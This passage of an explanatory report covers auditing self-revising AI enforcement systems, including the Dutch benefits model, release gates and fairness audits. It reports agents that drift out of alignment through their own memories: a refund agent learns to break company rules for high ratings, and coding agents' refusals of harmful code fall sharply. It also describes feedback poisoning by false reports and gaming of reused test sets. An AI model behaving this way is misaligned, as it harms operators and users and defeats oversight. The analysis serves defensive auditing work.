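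Ensign and colleagues propose drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new ball only if the second one has the other colour. Discoveries in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood then count for less. The expected gains become 0.06 × *p* × (1 − *p*) and 0.05 × *p* × (1 − *p*). Their ratio is always 6 to 5, so the urn settles at 55% red.

The loop is worse if the operator records a hit even when the suspicion was wrong. According to Vice, Amnesty International found that police in a Dutch project called Sensing entered investigations of flagged cars in their databases as related to "mobile banditry", even when a car had been flagged by mistake.

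A system can also change how people behave. Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. Suppose also that the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. If the lender first predicts 4%, it observes 6%. It retrains and predicts 6%, then observes 7%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 8%.

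At 8% the predictions are exactly right, although half of the defaults result from the lender's own pricing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. They proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people react weakly enough to the predictions. If each extra point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of actual risk, the lender's predictions would rise with every retraining. An auditor shouldn't take it as a good sign that a self-revising system has stopped changing, because it may only have adapted to the conditions it created.

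### Reviewers who see the system's advice first

Having people review every case avoids selective labels, but the system can still influence their answers. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that showing auditors at SF Express the software's recommendation could have inflated the measured accuracy by an unknown amount. They call this the most important methodological caveat for anyone who uses such labels to evaluate a system rather than only to trigger revisions.

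Suppose auditors working alone would agree with the software in 77% of cases, and that seeing its advice changes their minds in a fifth of the rest. Measured accuracy is then 77 + 4.6 = 81.6%, although the rules are no better. The auditors also report fewer errors, which slows correction because the company's design starts a new round of refinement once about five similar errors have accumulated. Zha and colleagues also envisage letting high-confidence cases skip human review as accuracy improves. The inflated figure could then justify removing the reviews that might have shown it was inflated.

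Zha and colleagues propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing the software's output. An operator could do this continuously by hiding the output in a random share of cases. With 2,000 cases in each group, hidden and shown, a gap of 4.6 points would be more than three times its standard error.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

Some AI agents store notes on past tasks and consult them during later ones, so their own actions produce most of the evidence they learn from. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent that remembered its conversations and the ratings customers gave it. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating,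 from which it concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories of this kind for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance. Seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 72% of cases on average when given these memories, and never did so without them. The researchers designed the histories to contain a misleading shortcut, so the 72% shows that such memories can mislead models but doesn't measure how often this would happen in normal use. Telling the agents to treat memories only as references reduced the figure to 51%.

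In another test, a coding agent summarised its strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming problems. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With the summaries in its instructions, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience alone can cause such a decline. They had agents based on seven models learn only from benign tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful ones. Each model carried out more harmful tasks after learning than before on all three safety tests, with increases of about 2 to 14 percentage points.

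The longer instructions might have caused this, regardless of what the memories contained. To check, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that five of the models carried out when they updated their memories during use.

| Model | No memories | Memories of benign tasks | Extra instructions instead |
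|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore accounts for most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had become unsafe and found that the memories mostly described how to complete a task, and almost never when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe. Adding memories of refusals largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

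Neither team tested a system whose only job is enforcement. An enforcement system doesn't carry out requests, so the closest equivalent would be a bias towards whichever verdict is most common in its memory. A moderation system that stored a random selection of its decisions would mostly store decisions to allow content, while a fraud system that stored only its successes would mostly store blocked payments. These experiments don't show whether either system would become biased as a result. The agents also had no release gate, and a gate that tested them on harmful requests would probably have caught a drop in refusals from 99% to 54%.

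The refund agent is the closest match, because it applied a company's rules and learned from customers who benefited when it broke them. A moderation system that learns from appeals or satisfaction ratings has the same problem. The operator has to test the whole memory on forbidden cases after every update, not just check that each stored example is harmless, because one bad entry can change behaviour suddenly.

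Prompting alone is unlikely to solve this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* and found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Deleting the bad entry may not be enough either, because the system may already have used it to write others. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which covers 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair those later entries.

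### Deliberately false feedback

The misleading feedback described so far is accidental, but people who gain from wrong verdicts may also supply it on purpose, which is known as feedback poisoning. Spammers can appeal every removal in the hope of training the filter to allow their posts, and a political group can report its opponents' posts as violations.

An attacker can influence what the system learns by controlling a small share of the feedback. Suppose a network receives 10,000 reports a week, 20 of which concern posts about a small religious festival. If an attacker adds 80 false reports about those posts, they make up less than 1% of all reports but 80% of those about the festival. An operator that monitors only the overall quality of reports would miss the attack, and the system could learn to remove posts about the festival.

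One defence is to have a person confirm each trigger before the system drafts a revision, as Sangfor's staff do. The reviewer can check whether the posts break the policy, and whether the reports came from new or connected accounts. But if a system proposes 300 triggers a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the operator needs 50 hours of staff time a day. Checking also delays the response to real threats, and attackers can lengthen the delay by flooding the queue. Reviewers under time pressure may start to approve whatever the system proposes.

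The operator can reduce the work by limiting how much any one account, or group of similar accounts, can contribute to a revision. It could then require human confirmation only for revisions that affect many cases or rely on only a few sources. These limits make an attack harder, but they also give less weight to honest users who organise to report a real problem.

### The Dutch benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefits to review. Every month the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and staff reviewed as many of the riskiest as they had time for. The model was part of a larger scandal in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*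 (2021) describes the model as a black box with a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it worked without programmers specifying how.

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, explained the updates in a letter to parliament. As new examples of correct and incorrect applications came in, the model recalculated which indicators and cut-offs best told the two apart. "Self-learning" is therefore a fair description of how it set its weights and cut-offs, but data analysts and enforcement staff decided which indicators it could use. People also made every decision about a benefit.

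Some of the examples the model learned from were cases the authority already suspected. The developers trained the first version partly on checked cases from a register of fraud signals. Staff reviewed every application from people on a watch list, and later versions also learned from those reviews. The Staatssecretaris did not say whether the authority used reviews of other applicants in the same way, so it isn't clear how much the model learned from cases it had selected itself.

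The labels were also doubtful. Until October 2019, staff applied the law so strictly that one missing document, or a small unpaid part of the parent's contribution, could lead them to treat a whole claim as unjustified. The benefits agency later studied how staff had handled the selected cases, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). In a sample of 600 childcare applications, staff had asked for more information in 448 cases and received no reply or an incomplete one in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221 cases, and in the rest they went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit. If the authority used such cases as examples of incorrect applications, the model was partly learning to predict which people would not fully answer a request for information.

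The official *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (April 2022) shows whom the model selected. Among childcare applicants, 21% of those selected did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. 23% had a partner, compared with 86%, and their average income was €14,948, compared with €38,485. Part of the difference could reflect the benefit rules, since people on low incomes receive the largest payments and so risk the largest repayments. But the model also used Dutch nationality directly as an indicator, along with the time since the applicant received a citizen service number, as a measure of time spent in the country.

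The authority had few means of checking the model while it was in use. It had no data department for benefits and no adequate professional oversight of such models, and it adopted a data protection assessment only in March 2021, after it had stopped using the model. According to Amnesty International, the staff who reviewed applications did not learn why an application had scored highly, so they were poorly placed to notice a misleading indicator. Outside bodies carried out the serious checks later. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the use of nationality and found it unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the model had included no statistical correction for bias.

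By then, nobody could fully reconstruct what the model had done. The 2022 analysis could not determine how much each indicator had contributed, because the indicators and their scores had changed so often and the model had weighed them in combination. The scores for 2014 could no longer be retrieved from the archive, and the analysis left out 2013.

Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 selected applications. The authority could not tell whether this rate was unusually high because it had no random sample of other applications to compare it with. If staff had reviewed ordinary applications just as strictly, they might have reduced or stopped many of those benefits too. The 2024 study found no sign that staff treated the selected applicants more harshly than people in other checks. However, those people had also been picked as high-risk, and the comparison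 group for housing benefit was unsuitable. The study did not assess whether the model had selected the right people. The 2022 analysis recommends random samples or control groups for future models.

### A blind audit sample

An audit sample avoids most of these problems. The operator draws cases at random with known probabilities, and people label them without seeing the system's verdict or score. The sample should mix allowed and removed cases, because reviewers who know that every case was removed already know the verdict.

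For posts, the operator only needs to keep copies. For loans and payments, it has to let some cases through to learn the outcome. If it randomly accepts one in 50 of the applicants it would otherwise decline, each applicant accepted this way counts as 50 people in the calculation.

Missed violations are hard to estimate from a random sample, mainly because they are rare. Suppose a filter allows 1,000,000 items a day, of which 500, or 0.05%, are violations. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. About a quarter of the time, it would contain two or fewer, or eight or more, and the operator would estimate 200 or fewer missed violations, or 800 or more.

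A more efficient method, stratified sampling, divides the items by score and samples more heavily where violations are likely. Each sampled item then counts for as many items as it represents. An item with a 1 in 25 chance of selection, for example, counts as 25. The estimated number of violations is the sum of 1 ÷ (selection probability) over all the violations in the sample.

| Score | Items allowed | True violations | Sample size | Weight per item | Violations expected in sample | Weighted estimate |
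|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 150 | 4,000 | 25 | 6 | 150 |
| Low | 890,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 178 | 0.28 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500 | 10,000 | | about 36 | 500 |

Reviewers now find about 36 violations instead of five, which also gives the operator more examples to study. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 220 violations to about 120. A simple random sample would need about 32,000 items to be equally precise. Without the weights, the operator would calculate a violation rate of 36 in 10,000, about seven times the true rate.

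The low-scoring half of the sample is the only part that can reveal violations the classifier doesn't recognise, so it is worth reviewing even though reviewers will probably find nothing there. If scammers discovered a wording that always scores low and got 1,000 posts through every day, the 5,000 low-scoring items in the sample would contain about six of those posts.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most here too. If they wrongly label 0.5% of permitted items as violations, they will report about 25 false violations among the 5,000 low-scoring items. With a weight of 178, these would add about 4,450 violations to an estimate that should be 500. A second reviewer should check every reported violation without knowing what the first one decided. If the two make their mistakes independently, the expected error falls to about 22 violations. The operator can mix these items with others to keep the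 second reviewer from guessing the first one's decision.

The operator should record each item's selection probability when it draws the sample, because the next revision may change the scores. It can then test later versions on the same labelled items with the same sampling weights, as long as the items stay out of the training data. The first round of labelling takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds an item, and the operator needs fresh samples as the traffic changes.

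## Approving revisions without letting small losses add up

An operator can use an audit sample to estimate how well a revision performs, but it still has to decide how large a loss to accept and which earlier version to compare the revision with. If each version only has to be about as good as the last, small losses can add up over many releases. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this bio-creep. A drug can win approval if a trial shows it is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with its predecessor, the newest can end up much worse than the first, even though every trial succeeded.

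*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies bio-creep in medical software that changes after release. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers make some changes under a plan approved in advance, but had not said what rules the plan should set for accepting a change.

### What counts as good enough

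A release gate could demand that a revision be better on every measure. This would block many useful revisions, because a filter that catches more violations usually removes more permitted posts too. Feng and colleagues instead use a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss on a measure that the operator will accept. Their measures are recall, which doctors call sensitivity, and specificity, the share of permitted cases that the system leaves alone. A revision is acceptable compared with an earlier version if it meets two conditions:

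- On every measure, it scores no more than the margin below the earlier version.
- On at least one measure, it scores higher.

They set the margin at 0.05 for both measures, which would be far too large for a filter that looks for rare violations. The filter in the first section has a specificity of 99.4% and already removes 6,000 permitted posts a day. A margin of 0.05 would let a revision remove another 49,500 a day, while a margin of 0.0005 would allow about 500 more.

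The gate has only a sample of labelled cases, so it needs a statistical test. If it tests at the 5% level, a revision that is really unacceptable passes at most 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues compared several policies for choosing what to test against:

- Approve every revision without a test.
- Test each revision against the last approved version.
- Test each revision against the first version.
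- Test each revision against every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals with an error budget.

### Twenty acceptable revisions

To see how bio-creep works, suppose a system starts with recall and specificity both at 0.80. Each revision lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one revision to the next.

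| Revision | Recall | Specificity | Compared with the last version | Compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | | |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Acceptable | Worse on both |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Acceptable | Better on neither |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Acceptable | Worse on both |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 | Acceptable | Worse on both |

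Every revision loses only half the margin and improves something, so it is acceptable compared with its predecessor. But each pair of revisions lowers both measures by 0.0125, so after twenty revisions both have fallen by 0.125, two and a half times the margin.

This can happen even if the manufacturer is honest. It might simplify its model a little each time to make it cheaper or easier to understand, or repeatedly fit the model too closely to its training data.

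Larger samples do not help, because each revision is acceptable under the rule and isn't approved through statistical error. With more labelled cases, the gate can confirm a gain of 0.0125 sooner, so it approves revisions faster and the system declines faster.

### Spending and earning back an error budget

An approval counts as bad under the error budget if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. Revision 2 in the table would be a bad approval because it is worse than the first version on both measures.

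Suppose an operator proposes one revision a week and wants the expected number of bad approvals in any 20 weeks to be at most 0.2. The chance of one or more bad approvals in that period is then at most 20%. A test at the 1% level adds at most 0.01 to the expected number, so the operator could test all 20 revisions at that level. It could also test one important revision at the 10% level, which would leave 0.10 for the other 19. A higher level makes both good and bad revisions more likely to pass. Once a test is more than 20 weeks old, it no longer counts toward the 0.2 limit, and the operator can use that test's share for new ones.

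If the operator never got any of its budget back, it would eventually have so little left that hardly any revision could pass. But returning budget means the limit holds only within each 20-week window, so the expected number of bad approvals could reach about five over ten years. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no policy of this kind can limit errors indefinitely without blocking many good revisions. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling the revisions in between.

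Testing against every approved version doesn't use up the budget faster, because the gate makes the comparisons in a fixed order, starting with the oldest version and stopping at the first failure. The gate can approve a bad revision only by wrongly passing it on the first comparison it should fail. At the 1% level, this happens at most 1% of the time, however many comparisons follow.

A variant of this policy lets the operator gain extra budget through real improvements. When an approved version proves at least as good as the current benchmark on every measure and better on at least one, it becomes the new benchmark. The budget is 0.2 × (1 + the number of new benchmarks in the window), so one new benchmark doubles it to 0.4. Other approvals don't increase the budget, because otherwise a manufacturer could switch back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the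 other and gain more budget every time.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps. In the first simulation, the proposals followed the pattern in the table above. In the second, they improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the manufacturer retrained a model on a growing amount of data, so the proposals usually got better. Specificity followed much the same pattern as recall.

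| Policy | Steady decline: final recall | Decline and improvement: final recall | More data: average recall over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Test against the last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Test against the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Test against every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
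| The same, with budget for benchmarks | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

In the first simulation, testing each revision against the previous version led to bio-creep. The gate approved about nine revisions in 200 steps, and the system lost about seven percentage points on both measures. Testing against the first version prevented nearly all of this loss.

In the second simulation, however, testing against the first version did badly. The first version had a recall of only about 0.70, and the proposals soon reached about 0.80. When they got worse again, a proposal with a recall of 0.75 was clearly worse than the version in use but still easily beat the first one. With that test, the gate approved about 42 revisions in 100 steps, many of them bad. Testing against the last version worked best here because the gate kept the good version and rejected the worse proposals that followed.

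An operator can't know in advance which of these situations it will face. Testing against every approved version did well in both, because the comparison set always contains the best version so far, but it also makes good revisions take longer to pass. In the third simulation, every policy that allowed changes eventually reached a recall of at least 0.95, but those with an error budget took longer. The operator also has to keep every approved version in working order, which could take a lot of resources if the system releases one every day.

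### Sangfor's gate

Sangfor's gate lets each new version score up to 5 points below the last one, so it follows the policy that led to bio-creep in the simulation. The table compares the scores Ming and colleagues measured with the lowest scores the gate would have allowed if every later version had lost the full 5 points.

| Threat | F1 when the guardrail first learned it | F1 in the sixth version | Lowest F1 the rule allowed |
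|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 96.7 | 96.2 | 71.7 |
| False territorial claims | 99.0 | 99.1 | 79.0 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 99.2 | 99.2 | 84.2 |
| Gambling | 98.6 | 98.2 | 88.6 |
| Role-play | 98.4 | 97.9 | 93.4 |

No score fell by more than 0.6 points over the six releases, and the largest drop in a single release was 0.8 points, on gambling, so there is no sign of bio-creep. The gate never had to stop a loss of this kind, so the stability probably comes from the training method, which reuses examples of every earlier threat.

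After ordinary training, the fifth version scored 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than the fourth on all four earlier threats. The gate allowed losses of this size, so the version went through corrective training only because it scored 93.5 on the new threat, role-play, where it needed 95. The correction happened to raise the other scores as well. If the role-play score had been two points higher, Sangfor would have released a version that was worse than the fourth on every earlier threat.

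A five-point drop in F1 can also be a large loss. A version that started with a perfect score could miss 12 of the 128 harmful cases in the test set for dangerous safety advice after a revision and still pass, because its F1 would be 95.1. Sangfor could limit the total loss by also comparing each version with the one that first learned the threat.

### Testing many revisions on the same cases

Ming and colleagues scored every version on the same test cases. Reusing the cases makes the scores comparable, but it becomes risky when the results influence what the developer tries next. A revision can pass because it suits the quirks of those cases, and the developer may build on it. After many rounds, the system's test scores can rise while its performance in actual use stays the same or gets worse.

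*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulates a developer who does this deliberately. The developer started with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse. The developer then made 50 small changes, testing each on the same 100 cases at the 10% level, and whenever a change passed, pushed the model further in the same direction. In 75% of runs, at least one harmful change passed the gate. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

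A self-revising system is especially prone to this because it can draft and test fifty patches, while a person might tire or become suspicious before then. If it also reads the cases that a patch got wrong, it can write a rule that fits exactly those cases. It therefore needs one set of cases for drafting patches and a separate set for the approval gate.

As the first step of their remedy, Feng and colleagues propose telling the developer only whether a revision has passed. This limits how much the developer can learn about the test cases and makes it possible to count every test the developer might run. There is one possible first revision. The second can depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possibilities for the second and four for the third. That makes seven possible tests for three revisions, and 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 for fifteen.

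The simplest way to limit the overall chance of a bad approval to 10% is to divide it equally among all of these tests. With fifteen revisions, each would then have to pass at a level of about 0.000003, which most good revisions would fail. Feng and colleagues improve on this in three ways:

1. When a revision passes, later tests inherit its share of the 10%. This is safe because the aim is to avoid even one bad approval. If the revision was good, the gate has made no mistake and can use the share again. If it was bad, the gate has already failed, and further mistakes don't change that.
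2. Successive revisions are often similar, so their test results tend to agree. The gate can take this into account and set less strict levels.
3. The developer can describe in advance how it expects to update the model. The closer the real revisions stay to that plan, the less the gate has to allow for other possibilities.

In a simulation with 800 test cases and fifteen mostly good revisions, equal division approved two revisions on average. Inheriting shares raised the average to 4.5, allowing for similarity raised it to 5, and using a plan raised it to 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with a plan and 0.75 with equal division. The methods ranked in the same order for a model that predicted dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, but the differences were smaller.

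A plain yes or no frustrates developers, who usually want to know why a revision failed. They can investigate using their own development cases, as long as the test cases stay hidden. An outside auditor could hold the test cases and return only the verdict, which would also stop the operator from looking at them.

### When conditions change

An error budget works as described only if the cases keep coming from the same population. In their bio-creep study, Feng and colleagues tested what happens when the population changes. In one simulation, each proposed revision was worse than the current version on average, but its quality rose and fell over time, so it sometimes looked better. The policy with an error budget approved some of these revisions, and its recall averaged 0.687 over the whole run, compared with 0.712 if the first version had been kept. A bad approval is also harder to define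 in such conditions, since a version that is worse this month may be better next month.

Feng later developed a method called learning to approve for use when conditions change. It runs several approval policies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those that have had smaller losses. After each period, it multiplies each policy's weight by e^(−*r* × *loss*), where *r* is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two policies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period. With a learning rate of 1.6, about the average in Feng's simulations, the better policy has 58% of the weight after one period and 83% after five.

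The system can also decline to decide a case, which counts as a fixed loss. Feng proves that if conditions never change by more than a set amount between periods, the average loss will stay below that fixed loss plus a margin. In simulations with both stable and changing conditions, a version of the method with twelve policies did at least as well as the best single policy.

In exchange, the operator accepts a limit that applies only to the average over the whole period, so a bad version can be in use for a while if better results at other times make up for it. The limit also depends on the penalty for abstaining, not on how well earlier versions performed. In the simulations, Feng set the margin at 60% of that penalty, which equalled the average loss of the first version. The system could therefore be considerably worse than the first version and still meet the guarantee. Because the method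 can combine the predictions of several versions, an auditor may also find no single version responsible for a decision.

Abstaining must also be a realistic option. A hospital can ignore a prediction and let a doctor decide, but a social network with a million posts a day would need more than 8,000 hours of staff time a day to review each one for 30 seconds. The operator couldn't use a frozen reference instead, because the proof assumes that the loss from abstaining is fixed, and the reference's error rate may rise as conditions change.

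Leaving a model unchanged can also make its predictions worse over time. Feng trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict star ratings from the text, then left it unchanged for a decade. Its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. On hospital records from a similar period, approving every update without a test gave the lowest average loss of all the policies. Feng still considers that policy too risky to use, because nothing would have protected patients if the updates had been bad.

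### Differences between groups

A revision can pass all of these tests and still harm one group of users, such as the dialect speakers in the first section, if its new mistakes all affect that group.

The acceptability rule already lets the operator treat each group's recall and specificity as separate measures, each with its own margin. However, small groups have few labelled cases, so a good revision will often fail for lack of data.

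Another approach is to certify in advance which updates would leave a disparity unchanged. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* develops this mainly for statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the share of cases that get a certain verdict, which for a filter could be the difference in removal rates. The owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those with the same disparity as the current one. The auditor needs to find only one such model in a weak audit, but all of them in a strong audit. After a strong audit, the owner can switch to any of these models without changing the certified disparity by more than a small tolerance.

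For a finite list of *N* models, the number of cases a weak audit needs is on the order of

(18 ÷ *e*²) × ln(8*N* ÷ *d*),

where *e* is the permitted error and *d* is the permitted chance of failure. With both at 0.05, this gives about 86,000 cases for a thousand models and 136,000 for a million. The size of the list matters much less than the precision, since halving the permitted error quadruples the number of cases. People don't have to label these cases, because statistical parity depends only on the system's verdicts and each person's group. For the same reason, it gives no information about whether the verdicts are right.

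The list can also be infinite, as long as the models on it are not too flexible. If they can produce any pattern of verdicts on arbitrarily large sets of cases, no number of cases is enough. This method suits a system that only moves a threshold between 0.70 and 0.90, because the auditor can check the whole range, but it is much harder to apply to a language model that can write any rule. The certificate also assumes a fixed population, so it could stop being valid when users change, even if the model stays the same.

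The method has had only a small test, on data about criminal defendants and school students. The owner started with a simple model and replaced it with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated disparity was 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students. Both errors exceed the study's tolerance of 0.005 for matching models.

### Did the updates reduce the disparity?

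An auditor can also compare the updated model with a frozen reference model retrospectively. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examined how reliable this comparison is. In each of ten periods, both models judge the same newly labelled cases. The auditor calculates each model's gap in recall between two groups, ignoring which group is ahead, and subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's. The average over the ten periods shows whether updating increased or reduced the disparity.

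The gaps in this calculation are biased upward because the auditor ignores their sign. Suppose the frozen model has a recall of exactly 50% in both groups, so the true gap is zero. In any sample, one group's measured recall will be slightly higher by chance. These differences would average to zero if the auditor kept the sign, but without it they all count as positive. With 500 violations from one group and 2,000 from the other, the measured gap would average about 2 percentage points.

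Now suppose the updated model has a recall of 50% in one group and 55% in the other. Chance rarely reverses the order of the groups, so the average measured gap is 5.04 points, close to the true gap of 5. The auditor will therefore measure an average increase of about 3 points, although the true increase is 5. With 25 violations in one group and 100 in the other, the average measured increase would be only 0.9 points. The bias makes this harmful update look less harmful, and it would also understate the improvement from an update that removed a 5-point gap.

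Averaging over ten periods reduces random variation to about a third of its size in a single period but leaves the bias unchanged, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong number. In 2,000 simulated audits of this example with the larger samples, a standard 95% confidence interval contained the true increase only 12% of the time. The interval still led to the correct conclusion that the gap had grown in 58% of audits, and it never led to a wrong conclusion.

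The method used to calculate the interval can also change the auditor's conclusion. The percentile method resamples the labelled cases thousands of times, recalculates the result each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate. Suppose the estimated change in the gap is −1.6 points and the percentile interval runs from −2.6 to 0.2. The basic interval then runs from −3.4 to −0.6. If the auditor declares a reduction whenever the whole interval is below −0.5, they would declare one only with the basic method, although both intervals have the same width and come from the same data.

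Ceross and Zhu compared the methods in 2,000 audits of models whose true disparities they could calculate, with 1,250 labelled cases in each period. They also tried the basic method with smaller resamples.

| Method | Intervals containing the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Share of conclusions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
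| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

Switching from the percentile to the basic method produced nearly five times as many correct conclusions and fourteen times as many wrong ones. In 13 of the 43 wrong conclusions, the auditor would have announced a reduction in disparity that hadn't happened. An operator that could choose the method after seeing the results would be tempted to pick whichever favoured it. Ceross and Zhu recommend fixing the decision margin beforehand and justifying the choice of method for the data. They don't recommend one method for all cases, because the methods ranked differently across their simulations.

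The table also shows that these audits need a lot of data. Each used 12,500 labelled cases, yet 96% of the audits were inconclusive with the percentile method. An inconclusive audit is not evidence that the updates were harmless.

Even a real reduction in the gap may not be an improvement, because it can come from worse results for the group that was ahead. Reporting each group's recall and false positive rate would reveal this. In an example with US census data, Ceross and Zhu found that updating reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but increased it by 0.5 points when they weighted each record by the number of people it represents. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both cases.

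### Shadow running and staged release

All these tests need verdicts from the old and new versions on comparable cases. In shadow running, the new version judges live cases while the old one still makes the enforcement decisions. The operator then has two verdicts on every case, and can also run older approved versions on the same cases.

Shadow running can save a lot of labelling, because only the cases on which two versions disagree affect the difference between them. Revision A in the first section removes 2,200 more posts a day than the version before it, of which 200 are violations and 2,000 are permitted. If reviewers label a random sample of 220 of these posts, they will find about 20 violations. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 200 more violations caught, with a standard error of about 40. Reviewers would have to label about 100,000 posts chosen at random from all traffic to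 find 220 on which the versions disagree.

The operator still needs a general audit sample to turn these numbers into rates. Catching 200 more violations a day raises recall by two percentage points if 10,000 occur daily, and by 20 points if 1,000 do. To compare gaps between groups, the operator also needs each version's recall in each group, which the disagreements alone don't provide.

Shadow running doesn't solve the selective labels problem, since the old version still decides which payments go through. It also can't show how users and criminals will react to the new version. A staged release solves both problems by letting the new version decide a small random share of cases. The operator increases that share if the results are good.

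The first stage is often too small to show whether a revision is good enough. The bank in the alert example faces 200 frauds a day and catches 75% of them. Suppose it eventually learns of every fraud and will accept a revision that catches at least 70%. If the new version decides 1% of payments for 30 days, it will face about 60 frauds. A revision as good as the current version would pass a test at the 5% level less than a quarter of the time. If it decides 10% of payments over the same period, it will face about 600 frauds and pass about 85% of the time. The 1% stage is useful mainly for catching disasters, such as a bug that blocks every foreign card.

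If the bank checks results daily and approves a revision on the first good day, it will approve too many bad revisions. Feng and colleagues avoid this by dividing each test's significance level among a planned number of checks. The bank also has to record which version it used to decide each payment, since two customers with identical payments may get different verdicts on the same day.

A month of testing is hard to reconcile with a system like Sangfor's, which can produce a new version in 16 hours to stop an attack already under way. An operator can instead release the revision at once and keep the old version running in shadow. The operator can then keep collecting paired verdicts and restore the old version if the new one turns out to be worse.

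## Whether people can read the revised rules and predict their effects

A revision can pass a release gate without anyone understanding it. The gate shows how the new version performs on the test cases, but the operator is also responsible for its verdicts on cases outside the test. If people can read the revised rule and predict its effects, they may notice a problem before such a case arrives.

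When an operator calls its rules readable, it may be claiming any of three things:

- People can read and understand the text.
- People can use the text to predict the system's verdicts.
- The text causes the verdicts, so changing the text changes them.

The rule "Remove posts that harm the community" is easy to read, but two careful readers would often predict different verdicts from it. They could make much better predictions from "Remove advertisements for gambling", but that rule may not be the cause of the verdicts. If the filter uses a language model that already classifies gambling as harmful, it may remove these advertisements with or without the rule. The operator might discover this only when it rewrites the rule to allow gambling advertisements and the filter keeps removing them.

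### The case for written rules

Concrete written rules can make AI systems more consistent. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise the rules for six AI agents gathering wood, stone and gems for two building projects in a simulated world. The best version had seven rules in order of priority, and the first was to deposit any needed resource immediately. It scored an average of 0.556 out of a possible 0.6 over ten runs (standard deviation 0.008). A version with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249 (standard deviation 0.05).

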